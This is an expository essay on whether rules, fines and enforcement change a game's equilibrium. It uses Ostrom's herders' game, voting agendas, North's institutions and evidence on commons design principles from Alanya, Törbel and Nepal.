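# Can Rules and Enforcement Change the Equilibrium of a Game?

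## Games, rules and equilibrium

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each person gains depends on others' choices as well as their own. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first large treatment in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and economists, political scientists, biologists and philosophers now use it to study bargaining, voting, pollution and war. A game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff each player gets from every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is for that player. Theorists use this information to work out what the players will do.

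Equilibrium analysis does not explain where a game's rules and payoffs come from. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, remark that economists usually treat a game as fixed from the players' point of view. Yet legislatures pass laws, regulators levy fines and neighbours sign contracts, hoping to change how people act. Theorists disagree about whether such measures change the game itself or only how people play it, and about who can make the change.

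### The herders' game

A small example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, the 2009 Nobel laureate in economics, introduces the vocabulary. *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her book *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990), assigns payoffs to Garrett Hardin's 1968 story of a pasture open to all. Two herders share a meadow that can feed only so many animals in a season. Each herder can restrain himself and graze half that number, or he can overgraze by putting out as many animals as he thinks he can sell at a profit. If both restrain themselves, each earns 10 units of profit. If both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. The table lists herder A's payoff first in each cell.

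| | B restrains | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | −1, 11 |
| **A overgrazes** | 11, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A earns 10 by restraint and 11 by overgrazing. If B overgrazes, A loses 1 by restraint and breaks even by overgrazing. Overgrazing leaves A one unit better off in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, one that is best for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both overgraze and earn nothing, although each would earn 10 if both restrained. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each do better by confessing whatever the other does.

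Ostrom assumes that both herders know the whole payoff table, so ignorance plays no part in the result. The herders lack a way to make binding promises. If A says "I will restrain if you will", the promise doesn't change the payoffs, and B still gains by overgrazing. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1951) studies games in which each player acts alone and distinguishes them from cooperative games, in which players can form coalitions that an umpire enforces.

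Nash's paper also defines what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one, provided that players may also choose at random between their options. In the herders' game, if both herders restrain, either can gain 1 by switching to overgrazing. If only one overgrazes, the other can gain 1 by overgrazing too. If both overgraze, either would lose 1 by switching to restraint, so this is the only equilibrium. Randomising adds no others, because restraint is worse for a herder whatever the other does and so can't be part of any equilibrium.

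An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good, and its stability matters for policy. The textbook CORE Econ explains that a tax or subsidy may create a new allocation, but the allocation will not last unless it is a Nash equilibrium. If somebody persuaded the two herders to show restraint for a season without changing the payoffs, each could still gain one unit by breaking the agreement.

The rules of a game are distinct from the players' feelings about the results. For a theorem about voting, the philosopher Allan Gibbard defined a game form as "a game without utilities attached to outcomes" (*Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, 1973). The economist Leonid Hurwicz explained the difference in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), with the example of an election, in which the outcome is who won and the payoff is how the voters feel about it. For the herders, the game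 form consists of their two options and what physically follows from each combination of choices, such as how many animals stand in the meadow and how much money each man takes home. The table of payoffs adds their preferences.

The same game form can therefore underlie different games. Suppose that each herder cares about his partner and counts the partner's profit at half the weight of his own. Mutual restraint is now worth 10 + 5 = 15 to each, while a lone overgrazer gets 11 − 0.5 = 10.5. A herder who restrains beside an overgrazer gets −1 + 5.5 = 4.5, more than the 0 he would get by overgrazing too. Restraint is now the dominant strategy, although no rule has changed. Any weight above one eleventh would have the same effect. Hurwicz distinguishes the game form from the payoffs because legislators can change the form directly but can affect the payoffs only through it.

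### Adding a fine

Ostrom next supposes that a central authority takes charge of the meadow and imposes a 2-unit fine on anyone who overgrazes. The authority detects every case and never makes a mistake. Subtracting 2 from each overgrazer's payoff gives a new table.

| | B restrains | B overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | −1, 9 |
| **A overgrazes** | 9, −1 | −2, −2 |

If B shows restraint, A now earns 10 by doing the same and 9 by overgrazing. If B overgrazes, A loses 1 by showing restraint and 2 by overgrazing. Restraint is therefore the dominant strategy for both herders, and each earns 10 in the only equilibrium.

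A smaller fine could also have made restraint dominant. With a fine of *f*, overgrazing pays 11 − *f* against a partner who restrains and −*f* against one who overgrazes, while restraint pays 10 and −1 respectively. Restraint is therefore dominant for any fine above 1, and at exactly 1 the herders are indifferent. This threshold is low compared with the harm, because overgrazing beside a restrained partner reduces that partner's payoff by 11, while the fine only has to cancel the overgrazer's own gain of 1.

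Fines can also work when punishment is uncertain, as long as the herders judge by their average payoffs and the authority never fines a herder who restrained. Deterrence then depends on the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A fine of 2 works if the authority catches more than half of all overgrazing, and a fine of 20 works if it catches more than one case in twenty.

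The example makes this look easier than it often is, partly because the temptation to overgraze is the same, 1 unit, whatever the partner does. If a lone overgrazer earned 13 instead of 11, a fine of 2 would still leave him with 11, against the 10 he gets by restraint. He would overgraze if his partner held back, but hold back if his partner overgrazed, losing 1 instead of 2. The game would then be what theorists call Chicken, with two lopsided equilibria in which one man overgrazes and the other holds back. Bruns (2018) maps such changes from one game to another in *From Tragedy to Win-win*. He shows that a prisoner's dilemma becomes a game without conflict only when each player comes to rank mutual restraint above overgrazing alone, and restraint beside an overgrazer above mutual overgrazing. The fine of 2 in Ostrom's table changes both rankings at once.

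The herders also always take the better option, however slight its advantage. Berahman and Eshaghi (2026) model people who respond less sharply, so that a better option attracts more choices but some people still choose the worse one. In their model a finite tax can reduce the old practice but cannot eliminate it. With a fine of *f*, restraint has an advantage of *f* − 1 over overgrazing, whatever the partner does. Under their response rule, known as logit, if the herders' sensitivity to payoffs is set at 1, the chance that a herder restrains is 1/(1 + e^(1−*f*)). This is about 27% with no fine, 50% at a fine of 1, 73% at a fine of 2 and 98% at a fine of 5. Restraint rises gradually with the fine instead of switching at a threshold, so a regulator has to decide how much overgrazing to tolerate.

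The second table also leaves out most of what a real authority would have to do, such as setting the fine at 2, knowing the meadow well enough to define overgrazing, watching the herders and collecting the fines. Ostrom points out that advocates of central control give little thought to the cost of such an agency and leave it out of the game. Restraint raises the herders' joint profit from 0 to 20, so an agency that cost more than 20 a season would use up the whole gain. Fines cannot cover that cost, because when they work nobody overgrazes and there is nothing to collect. The table also leaves out the collector's motive for enforcing the rule, and for this reason Ostrom calls outside coercion "at times a sleight-of-hand solution" in a later chapter of *Governing the Commons*.

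Economists call a rule exogenous when the theorist puts it into the model by assumption, and endogenous when the model explains it as the result of players' choices. The fine of 2 is exogenous because neither herder has any say in it. The absence of a fine in the first table is also exogenous.

### Three ways to change an equilibrium

The claim that the fine "changed the equilibrium" can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement about laws and penalties comes from failing to distinguish them.

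The fine replaces the game in the first table with the game in the second. Each game has one equilibrium, and the two equilibria differ. The equilibrium of the original game does not change, and if the authority left, the herders would return to that game and again have an incentive to overgraze. *The Republic of Beliefs* (Basu 2018), a lecture by the economist Kaushik Basu, describes treating a fine as a change of game as the traditional approach to law. Basu's example is a mining venture that an entrepreneur undertakes if revenue exceeds cost. Once a law forbids mining, the entrepreneur must also subtract the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, and some ventures are no longer worthwhile.

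A group can also move from one equilibrium to another within a single game, with no change in anyone's options or payoffs. This requires a game with more than one equilibrium, and the herders' game has more than one if they play it season after season. If there is a 90% chance of another season after each one, they can expect ten seasons on average. Each herder could always overgraze, or he could restrain himself until his partner overgrazes and then overgraze for good. If both follow the second plan, each expects 10 a season, or 100 in all. If one of them always overgrazes instead, he gets 11 in the first season and nothing afterwards, while his partner loses 1. If both always overgraze, both get nothing.

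Against a partner who follows the conditional plan, the same plan is best, since it yields 100 rather than 11. Against a partner who always overgrazes, overgrazing is best, since it yields 0 rather than −1. It is therefore an equilibrium for both herders to follow the conditional plan, and another for both always to overgraze. Bruns notes that repetition in general turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, named for Rousseau's hunters, who can share a feast if they work together but are safer chasing rabbits alone. With these payoffs, mutual conditional restraint is an equilibrium whenever the chance of another season is at least one in eleven. Two herders stuck in the bad equilibrium can get out without new payoffs, but each needs grounds to expect that the other will show restraint. A public announcement might supply those grounds.

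The remaining possibility is to make the choice of rule a move in the game. Suppose that before the season the herders vote on the fine of 2, which takes effect only if both vote yes. They know that with the fine each will restrain and earn 10, and that without it each will overgraze and earn nothing. A yes vote never hurts the voter, and it gains him 10 if the other also votes yes. In the natural equilibrium of this larger game, the herders adopt the fine and obey it, so the fine is now endogenous. However, two no votes are also an equilibrium, because neither herder can bring in the fine by changing only his own vote.

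Jackson and Wilkie build a larger game of this kind, in which players first make binding offers to pay one another for particular actions and then play the resulting game. Berahman and Eshaghi let people choose between "soft" transformations, which alter payoffs through taxes or subsidies, and "hard" ones, which delete or replace an action. For the herders, a hard transformation might be a fence that makes overgrazing impossible. A larger game still has rules that its players did not choose, such as the unanimity requirement in the herders' vote. Ostrom's later chapter treats this as normal, since every rule sits inside other rules that govern how people may change it, and a theorist can model how people choose the rules at one layer while holding the next layer fixed.

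### Five views of where rules come from

The weight one gives each of these senses depends on where one thinks rules come from, and there are five main views on this. Many theorists defend the usual practice of holding the rules fixed, arguing that an analysis in which everything can vary has nothing to reason from. Ostrom replies that people in a dilemma, unlike the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma, can often change its rules themselves. Hurwicz and others who work on mechanism design, the study of how to choose a game form that serves a given goal, treat the rules as an unknown to solve for. In Jackson and Wilkie's approach, the players alter one another's incentives through contractual offers that a court enforces. Basu argues that a law leaves the underlying game unchanged, as do Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite in *Laws and Authority* (2016). On this view, the game already includes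 the police, the judges and everyone else, and its only rules are physical, so a law can work only by changing what people expect of one another.

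## The case for treating rules as fixed

Most game theorists hold the rules fixed because a game is defined by its players, options and payoffs, so changing any of these produces a different game. In a non-cooperative game, as Briata (2010) explains in a doctoral thesis, players can communicate or commit themselves only in ways that the rules explicitly allow, so the rules should capture everything relevant. If the two herders really can sign a binding pledge, the theorist should have listed it among their moves. Someone who objects that they could sign one is therefore criticizing one description of the herders rather than the method. The theorist can correct the description and then hold the new rules fixed.

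R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa treated the rules as fixed in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*. They consider the objection that a prisoner might not betray his partner for fear of reprisals, and answer that the payoffs should already reflect everything the prisoner cares about, including reprisals and scruples. A theorist who left such things out, they say, should build a larger game in which breaking an agreement is one of the moves.

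Stating the rules in advance gives a prediction that the herders' behaviour can contradict. An analyst who may revise the rules during the analysis can explain any result, attributing overgrazing to the lack of a rule and restraint to a rule the herders must have made.

### What a dilemma shows about its cure

An analyst can treat the rules as fixed and still want them changed. Luce and Raiffa conclude that no play on the words "rational" and "irrational" can rescue the players of a prisoner's dilemma, and write, "There should be a law against such games!" They add that some people consider it an essential role of government to change the rules of a social "game" whenever its players, each pursuing their own ends, must reach a socially undesirable outcome. Their remark depends on analyzing the game with its rules fixed, which shows that the problem comes from the payoffs and that a remedy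 has to change the payoffs or the options.

Their example is a market of wheat farmers, each too small to affect the price. Invented numbers show how much a legislator can learn from the model. Suppose each farmer can sell one or two loads of wheat, ignoring costs. The price per load is 10 if everyone sells one and falls steadily as more farmers sell two, reaching 4 when all of them do. At any price, two loads earn twice as much as one, so selling two is the dominant strategy. Every farmer then earns 8, although each would have earned 10 if all had sold one.

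Suppose the government charges a levy on the second load. Selling one load becomes the dominant strategy only if the levy exceeds 10, the highest price a second load could fetch. With a levy of 6, farmers add second loads until the price drops to 6, at which point a second load brings in exactly what it costs. A farmer with one load earns 6, and a farmer with two earns 12 and pays 6. Every farmer is worse off than with no levy, unless the government hands the money back. Without a refund, only a levy above 8 leaves the farmers better off than they began. A legislator could learn this only by holding each levy fixed in turn and working out the result.

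The model isn't enough to decide whether the government should act. Luce and Raiffa point out that they have left out consumers, and that collusion among farmers may be undesirable once consumers are considered. In the example, a successful levy halves the supply of wheat and raises its price from 4 to 10.

### Institutions as the rules of the game

Douglass North, an economic historian who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics, extended this way of thinking from single markets to whole societies. *An introduction to institutions and institutional change* (North, 1990) defines institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", or more formally as "the humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction". North compares them to the rules of a team sport, which include unwritten codes of conduct as well as the rule book. Constitutions, laws and contracts are formal constraints, while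 customs, taboos and conventions are informal ones. Institutions in this sense correspond to the game form, so a historian can ask how an economy would have fared if the same people had lived under different rules.

North's own evidence complicates the comparison. In his book *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*, he observes that the same formal rules produce different outcomes when imposed on different societies, and that much of Japanese culture survived the American occupation after 1945. A defender of fixed rules can reply that these societies had different unwritten rules and so were playing different games. This reply is reasonable but hard to check, since North concedes that most informal constraints are hard to specify neatly and that clear tests of their importance are extremely difficult to devise. An analyst whose prediction fails can always blame a custom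 that nobody noticed, which weakens the discipline that fixed rules were meant to impose on explanations.

### The same voters under different rules

Voting gives a cleaner test because the rules are written down and the theorist can change them while holding preferences constant. Suppose three voters must choose one of three bills, a, b and c. From best to worst, voter 1 ranks them a, b, c; voter 2 ranks them b, c, a; and voter 3 ranks them c, a, b. Voters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, voters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and voters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. Whichever bill is in force, two voters would prefer another, so majority rule alone produces no stable outcome.

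Real legislatures do reach stable outcomes. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle explained this in 1979 with the idea of a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that is stable because procedure limits which proposals can come up and when. According to *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties*, this idea is the best-known reply to the theorems that predict endless instability under majority rule. In *Structure-induced equilibrium and legislative choice*, Shepsle and Weingast (1981) attribute the stability of real legislatures to the restrictions they place on dealing among members, and dismiss vote trading and coalition building as misleading explanations.

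One such restriction is the agenda. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) describes an agenda as a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each decided by a majority and each ruling out some options until one is left. Suppose the three voters first choose between a and b, and then between the winner and c. They know one another's rankings and look ahead, so they can see that a would lose to c in the second vote and that b would beat c. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between c and b.

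Voter 1 likes a best but votes for b, because a vote for a would help c win, and c is the bill voter 1 likes least. Voter 2 also votes for b, so b wins the first vote and then beats c. Other voting orders give other results.

| Order of votes | What the first vote really decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a against b, winner against c | c (if a wins) or b (if b wins) | b |
| b against c, winner against a | a (if b wins) or c (if c wins) | c |
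| c against a, winner against b | b (if c wins) or a (if a wins) | a |

The preferences are identical in all three rows, so the order of voting accounts for the whole difference. The argument assumes that each voter acts as if their vote might be decisive. Without that assumption, three votes for a in the first round of the first agenda would also be a Nash equilibrium, since no single voter could change the result.

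The format matters as well as the order. Under a Euro-Latin agenda, members consider one bill at a time and adopt the first that wins a majority. If the order is a, b, c and the voters reject a, they will choose between b and c, and b will win. The vote on a is therefore a choice between a and b, which a wins with the support of voters 1 and 3. With these rankings, the bill that comes up first always passes. The order a, b, c yields a in this format and b in the first row of the table.

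### Changing the rules as a move

People choose agendas, and a defender of fixed rules can model that choice as a move in a larger game, like the herders' vote on the fine. Suppose one voter chairs the meeting and chooses among the three orders in the table. As chair, voter 1 would pick the last order and get a, voter 2 would pick the first and get b, and voter 3 would pick the second and get c. The agenda is now endogenous, but something still has to determine who chairs the meeting and which orders the chair may choose.

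The chair also has to know what each order would produce before choosing one. Shepsle (2016) had become a critic of his earlier approach by the time he wrote *The Rules of the Game*, but he still calls fixed rules "not a bad starting point" there, reasoning that people can't choose rationally among institutions until they know the equilibrium under each. A theorist who wants to explain the choice of rules must therefore solve the fixed-rule games first.

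Letting players choose the rules can leave the theorist with no prediction. Suppose that the three voters choose the order of voting by majority, and that any of them may propose a different order at any time. The order that yields a defeats the order that yields b, by the votes of voters 1 and 3. The order that yields b defeats the one that yields c, which in turn defeats the one that yields a, so majority preference cycles among agendas just as it does among bills. The political scientist William Riker raised this problem in 1980, and Shepsle considers it a real difficulty for explaining rules as the equilibrium of a more basic game. He adds that actual institutions lie between this instability and the stability of a model with fixed rules, because people revise rules occasionally and break them fairly often while policy moves only a little.

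A defender of treating rules as fixed can point out that some rules change more slowly than others. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, report that in Ostrom's scheme of rules nested inside other rules, the higher layers are harder to change. Someone studying how firms write contracts this year can reasonably treat the constitution as fixed, much as an engineer designing a bridge treats the course of the river as fixed.

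### What the fixed model leaves out

Shepsle writes that this approach, which he took himself in 1979, explains little or nothing about where rules come from, why they last and why anyone obeys them. A defender can concede some of these points more easily than others.

The origin of rules is the easiest question to set aside. A levy of 6 has the same effect on the wheat market whoever proposed it, and every theory takes something as given. But ignoring where rules come from can mislead researchers when they turn to data. If only herders who already trust one another adopt a fine, researchers who compare meadows with and without fines will attribute some of the effects of trust to the fine.

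Over a short enough period, an analyst can also reasonably ignore whether rules will last. In North's account, pressure for change comes from shifts in relative prices or tastes. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, mention two of his examples, the effect of the Black Death on the supply of labour and the turn of opinion against duelling. If change comes from outside the game, an analyst can hold the rules fixed between shocks. The assumption is less safe when the game itself gives people a motive to rewrite its rules, as members of the US Senate have done with the rules on ending debate.

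Compliance is harder to set aside as outside the model's scope, because the model's prediction depends on it. Under the first agenda b wins, although voters 1 and 3, who form a majority, both prefer a. Only the rule against reopening the question stops them from replacing b. If they can hold another vote, the prediction of b is wrong even for that one afternoon.

Muthoo and Shepsle start from the tree of everything the players could physically do and define an institution as a pruning of that tree that removes the forbidden branches. Breaking a rule means taking a removed branch. On the full tree, "forbidden" is only a label and players take whichever branch gives them the highest payoff, while on the pruned tree the forbidden moves do not exist. Muthoo and Shepsle conclude that neither tree can represent rule breaking. They also pose a dilemma. If obeying a rule already serves everyone's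 interest, the rule is superfluous as a constraint, and if it does not, something must explain why people comply.

One defence of the pruned tree is Ariel Rubinstein's argument, in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* (1991), that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them. If it would never occur to voters 1 and 3 to reopen the question, the model should leave out that move. This assumption may well hold for settled customs, but it is a poor one where much is at stake, since a majority that has just lost its preferred bill has good reason to look for a way round the procedure.

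A fine leaves the forbidden act in the game and attaches a price to it, so the model no longer takes the herder's conduct as given, but it now takes the enforcer's conduct as given. North knew that this was a large assumption and wrote that "one cannot take enforcement for granted". His Nobel lecture lists enforcement as a component of institutions alongside formal and informal constraints. Even in slavery, his extreme case, a master does not police perfectly, because closer monitoring eventually costs more than it brings in. Greif and Kingston object that counting enforcement as a cost obscures the question of why people act as they do, but they regard the study of institutions as rules and the study of institutions as equilibria as complements.

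The three voters show how the two kinds of study fit together. Suppose that voters 1 and 3 reopen the question and replace b with a. Voters 2 and 3 can then reopen it again and replace a with c, the bill voter 1 likes least. If voter 1 expects the meeting to end there, voter 1 does better to leave b alone. Voter 3 can't reopen the question without another voter's support, so the rule survives with nobody to enforce it. The fixed-rule model shows that b is at risk from voters 1 and 3, but b survives because of what voter 1 expects the others to do next.

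## Ostrom's objection that players can change their own rules

Luce and Raiffa called for a law against games like the prisoner's dilemma but left open who would pass it. Many writers on the environment in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that it had to be a government, because people caught in such a game could not help themselves. Ostrom rejects that assumption in *Reflections on the commons*. She accepts that a theorist has to hold some constraints fixed to analyse a game, but she objects when policymakers take it on faith that only an outside authority, and not the users of a real pasture or fishery, can change those constraints. The prisoners in the story have to accept the district attorney's terms because they are in jail, but herders who share a meadow every summer may be able to agree on terms of their own.

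Ostrom calls this mistake the metaphorical use of a model. An observer notices that a fishery resembles Hardin's pasture in one or two respects, such as having many users and a shrinking resource, and calls it a tragedy of the commons. Readers then assume that the rest of the model fits too, including the users' inability to talk to, bargain with or punish one another. One example she gives is a 1980 speech in which the Canadian fisheries minister, Romeo LeBlanc, described how unregulated fishermen ruin themselves and their neighbours. Ostrom says he was wrong to imply that this was true of Canadian fisheries in general.

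The metaphor led to confident but contradictory advice. The political scientist William Ophuls concluded in 1973 that the case for a government with major coercive powers was "overwhelming", while Robert J. Smith wrote in 1981 that private property was "the only way" to avoid the tragedy. Both remedies are imposed on the herders from outside. Dividing the meadow also has a drawback if rain falls erratically, since one herder's half may be lush in a year when the other's cannot feed his animals. The herders could sell each other fodder or set up an insurance scheme, but sharing the whole meadow already spreads that risk.

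### An authority that makes mistakes

The analysis of the fine of 2 assumed that the authority never fined a herder who restrained. In Ostrom's example, the authority judges each herder correctly 70% of the time, so it fines 70% of overgrazers and 30% of those who restrain. A herder who restrains therefore loses 0.6 to fines on average, and an overgrazer loses 1.4.

| | B restrains | B overgrazes |
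|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 9.4, 9.4 | −1.6, 9.6 |
| **A overgrazes** | 9.6, −1.6 | −1.4, −1.4 |

If B holds back, A earns 9.6 by overgrazing and 9.4 by holding back. If B overgrazes, A loses 1.4 by overgrazing and 1.6 by holding back. Overgrazing is dominant again, and each herder loses 1.4, whereas with no authority they would have broken even.

Let *y* be the chance that the authority fines an overgrazer and *x* the chance that it fines a restrained herder. Against a restrained partner, restraint is better when 10 − 2*x* exceeds 11 − 2*y*, so *y* − *x* must exceed one half. The condition is the same against an overgrazing partner. If the authority judges overgrazers and restrained herders correctly with the same probability *p*, then *y* − *x* equals 2*p* − 1, and *p* must exceed 75%, the figure Ostrom gives.

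Enforcement fails here because the authority sometimes fines restrained herders. Catching 70% of overgrazers would otherwise be enough. Deterrence depends on how much more likely an overgrazer is to be fined than a restrained herder, so an authority that fined both equally often would deter nobody.

The 75% threshold also assumes a fine of 2, so a defender of central control could answer Ostrom by raising the fine. With a fine of *f*, restraint is dominant when *f* × (2*p* − 1) is greater than 1, so an authority that is right 70% of the time needs a fine above 2.5. A restrained herder would then pay about 0.75 a season in mistaken fines and still keep more than 9. At 60% accuracy, the fine has to exceed 5 and innocent herders pay about 2 each. At 52%, it has to exceed 25 and they would pay about 12 each, more than they earn from the meadow. A larger fine can make up for moderate errors but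 not for very poor judgement. The regulator also has to know how often it errs and how many animals the meadow can feed.

### A contract the herders write themselves

In Ostrom's alternative, the herders negotiate before the season over how to share the meadow and how to pay for enforcement. A contract takes effect only if both agree, and an outside enforcer then makes both keep it. Each herder would veto a proposal that gave him less than an equal share, so the only feasible contract divides both the grazing and the enforcement cost equally. If the enforcer charges each herder 3, each earns 7. If it charges each 10 or more, they refuse and go back to the original game, in which both earn nothing. If several arbitrators offered their services, the herders would hire the cheapest. Ostrom notes that businesses often use private arbitrators and that professional sports leagues employ their own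 monitors.

Either herder can refuse the contract, so neither can end up below 0, whereas an authority they did not choose could leave them both at −1.4. The comparison is a little uneven, though, because the contract's enforcer never makes a mistake, while the authority errs 30% of the time. If the herders hired an enforcer with the same error rate and the same fine of 2, their contract would fail too, and their only advantage would be that they could foresee this and decline to sign.

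Ostrom's reason for expecting better enforcement under a contract is therefore a claim about real herders. They know from experience how much grazing the meadow can support, they see one another's animals, and each has a motive to report a partner who cheats. An agency has to hire monitors and make sure they do their work. She grants that herders can misjudge the meadow, that their monitoring can break down, and that an enforcer may promise more than it delivers.

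Ostrom's contract game has fixed rules too. She disagrees with the advocates of outside control about which game describes a particular meadow, and officials can get this wrong. When users enforce an agreement among themselves without a government agency, an outsider may conclude that they have no rules.

Ostrom believes that this happened to village forests in Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India. Villagers there had long limited what each household could take. National governments took over the forests because they thought villagers could not manage them, and issued elaborate regulations. But they could not hire enough foresters to enforce the regulations, and paid them so little that many lived partly on bribes. The old limits lapsed and nothing effective replaced them, so the takeover put villagers in the prisoner's dilemma that reformers had thought they were already in.

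### Rules for making rules

The inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the ecologist Fikret Berkes studied, is Ostrom's first example of users who escaped. In the early 1970s, its roughly 100 fishers fought, sometimes violently, over the best spots. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than a decade trying out ways to share the water. Under the rules they settled on, the fishers list every usable site each September and draw lots for them. Each boat moves one site east every day until January and one site west every day from then until May, which gives everyone an equal chance at the migrating fish. The sites are far enough apart that nets at one do not block fish from reaching the next.

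The rotation also makes cheating easy to detect. A fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early in the morning and will find anyone who has taken his place. He defends his turn for his own benefit, and the other fishers back him because they want the same protection when their turns come. The fishers have settled the few violations by talking at the local coffeehouse.

*Governing the commons* sorts rules into three levels, and Alanya illustrates each. Operational rules govern daily conduct, such as which site a boat may fish today. Collective-choice rules determine how people make and change operational rules, as when the cooperative's members decide on a new rotation. Constitutional rules determine who may take part in those decisions and how. A Turkish law that gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements" comes close to a constitutional rule, and the cooperative's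 officials used it to justify their role. The fishers changed their operational rules without any change to that law.

Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, sets out when users will change their own rules. Each user estimates how much more he would earn under the new rules than under the old ones, then subtracts the costs of negotiating the rules, changing his own practices, and monitoring over the long run. If nobody expects a net gain, the rules stay the same. If some users do, the result depends on whether the collective-choice rule lets them act.

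Suppose a new limit on grazing would bring three herders gains of 10, 10 and 4 a season and cost each of them 5. The first two can adopt the limit under majority rule, but the third, who would lose 1, can block it if the decision must be unanimous. If the majority imposes the limit, the third herder has reason to resist, and Ostrom expects enforcement to cost more when many users stand to lose.

Conventional theory gives a reason to doubt that users will ever write their own rules. New rules benefit everyone in the group, whether or not they helped to write them, so each user would rather leave the work to others. Ostrom calls this a second-level dilemma, and monitoring the rules a third-level one. If the herders can't solve the first dilemma, it seems odd that they could solve it by solving two more. Ostrom answers that the higher-level problems can be much easier than the first. At Alanya,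 for example, the fishers have almost no monitoring work to share, because the person who catches a cheat was going to that site anyway.

Conditions elsewhere may be less favourable to self-organization. Ostrom's paper lists ten conditions that make it more likely. These include users noticing scarcity before the resource is beyond saving, depending on it for much of their living, caring about the future, trusting one another, and being free to make rules that officials will not overturn. An unpredictable supply makes agreement harder because users cannot tell whether a bad year is due to overuse or chance.

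### The design principles and the record

*Governing the commons* describes commons that have lasted for centuries, including those of the Swiss village of Törbel. In 1483, residents signed articles that set up an association to regulate the high pastures, forests and waste land. A 1517 rule barred citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. An official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half of each fine. The villagers themselves had in effect added a penalty to the herders' game and given the official a motive to enforce it.

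From cases like Törbel, Ostrom drew eight general design principles that long-lasting systems seemed to share, though their specific rules varied from place to place. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies, from which they drew 77 detailed cases. They split three of the principles in two, then assessed whether each principle held in each case and whether management succeeded. The table counts only cases with enough information to judge both.

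| Principle | Successes where it held | Failures where it held |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
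| 4a. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Governments respect users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Organization has several layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

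Every principle was more common among the successes, though the difference for the eighth was not statistically significant. Principle 3, which bears most directly on whether players can change their own rules, held in 77% of the successes and 30% of the failures. A 2025 review, *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, also supports Ostrom's principles and suggests why some of them help. For instance, settling who belongs gives users a group to identify with.

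Two forests in the hills of Nepal illustrate why it matters who pays the monitors. In Jylachitti, households paid for two guards and supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and residents had no say over their work, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, even of the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always gathered, and few people complied.

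The fishery at Chilika Lake in India failed in a different way. In the 1990s outsiders began to compete with the traditional fishing communities, and the users had no accessible way to settle the dispute. Violence in 1999 ended in the shooting of four people. The government then tried to mediate, with little success.

Graduated penalties, the fifth principle, seem to conflict with the earlier calculations, in which a fine had no effect unless it exceeded a threshold. In Ostrom's account, a first offender often pays very little, and the penalty grows if he offends again. She reasons that most users are willing to comply as long as others do, so a small first fine reminds the offender of the rule and reassures everyone else that somebody is watching.

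Another advantage is that heavy penalties for repeat offences fall mainly on persistent overgrazers, even when the authority is right only 70% of the time. If its mistakes are independent from season to season, it will condemn a restrained herder in two consecutive seasons 9% of the time and a persistent overgrazer 49% of the time.

The evidence for this principle is weaker than for most, and graduated penalties have little effect if they exist only on paper. Cox and colleagues cite three communities in Maharashtra, India, that all formally had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well. They also cite work by Frances Cleaver in western Zimbabwe, where villagers preferred spending time negotiating a consensus over water to punishing one another.

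### Are the successful commons a selected sample?

Ostrom chose her long-lived commons because they had lasted. Perhaps thousands of other villages adopted similar rules and failed, leaving little for a researcher to find. *Governing the commons* explains that Ostrom's colleagues listed nearly 1,000 case studies, and later almost 5,000, and kept only those based on long fieldwork with information on the resource, its users, their rules and the results. That screening improves the evidence but cannot add commons that no researcher visited.

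Hardin described herders as "locked into a system". A single village that escaped by changing its own rules is enough to refute the idea that users never can. Agrawal, Erbaugh and Pradhan (2023) mention several other historical examples, including the English common fields and the temples that allocate irrigation water in Bali. But these examples don't show how often groups succeed.

It is harder to show that the principles cause success. Ostrom's book includes a chapter on failed and fragile cases, and Cox and colleagues compare successes with failures, so neither relies only on successful cases. But trust among the users may explain both the monitoring and the healthy forest. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued in 1992 that the successful groups were communities of mutually vulnerable people, and that this explains why they could meet the principles.

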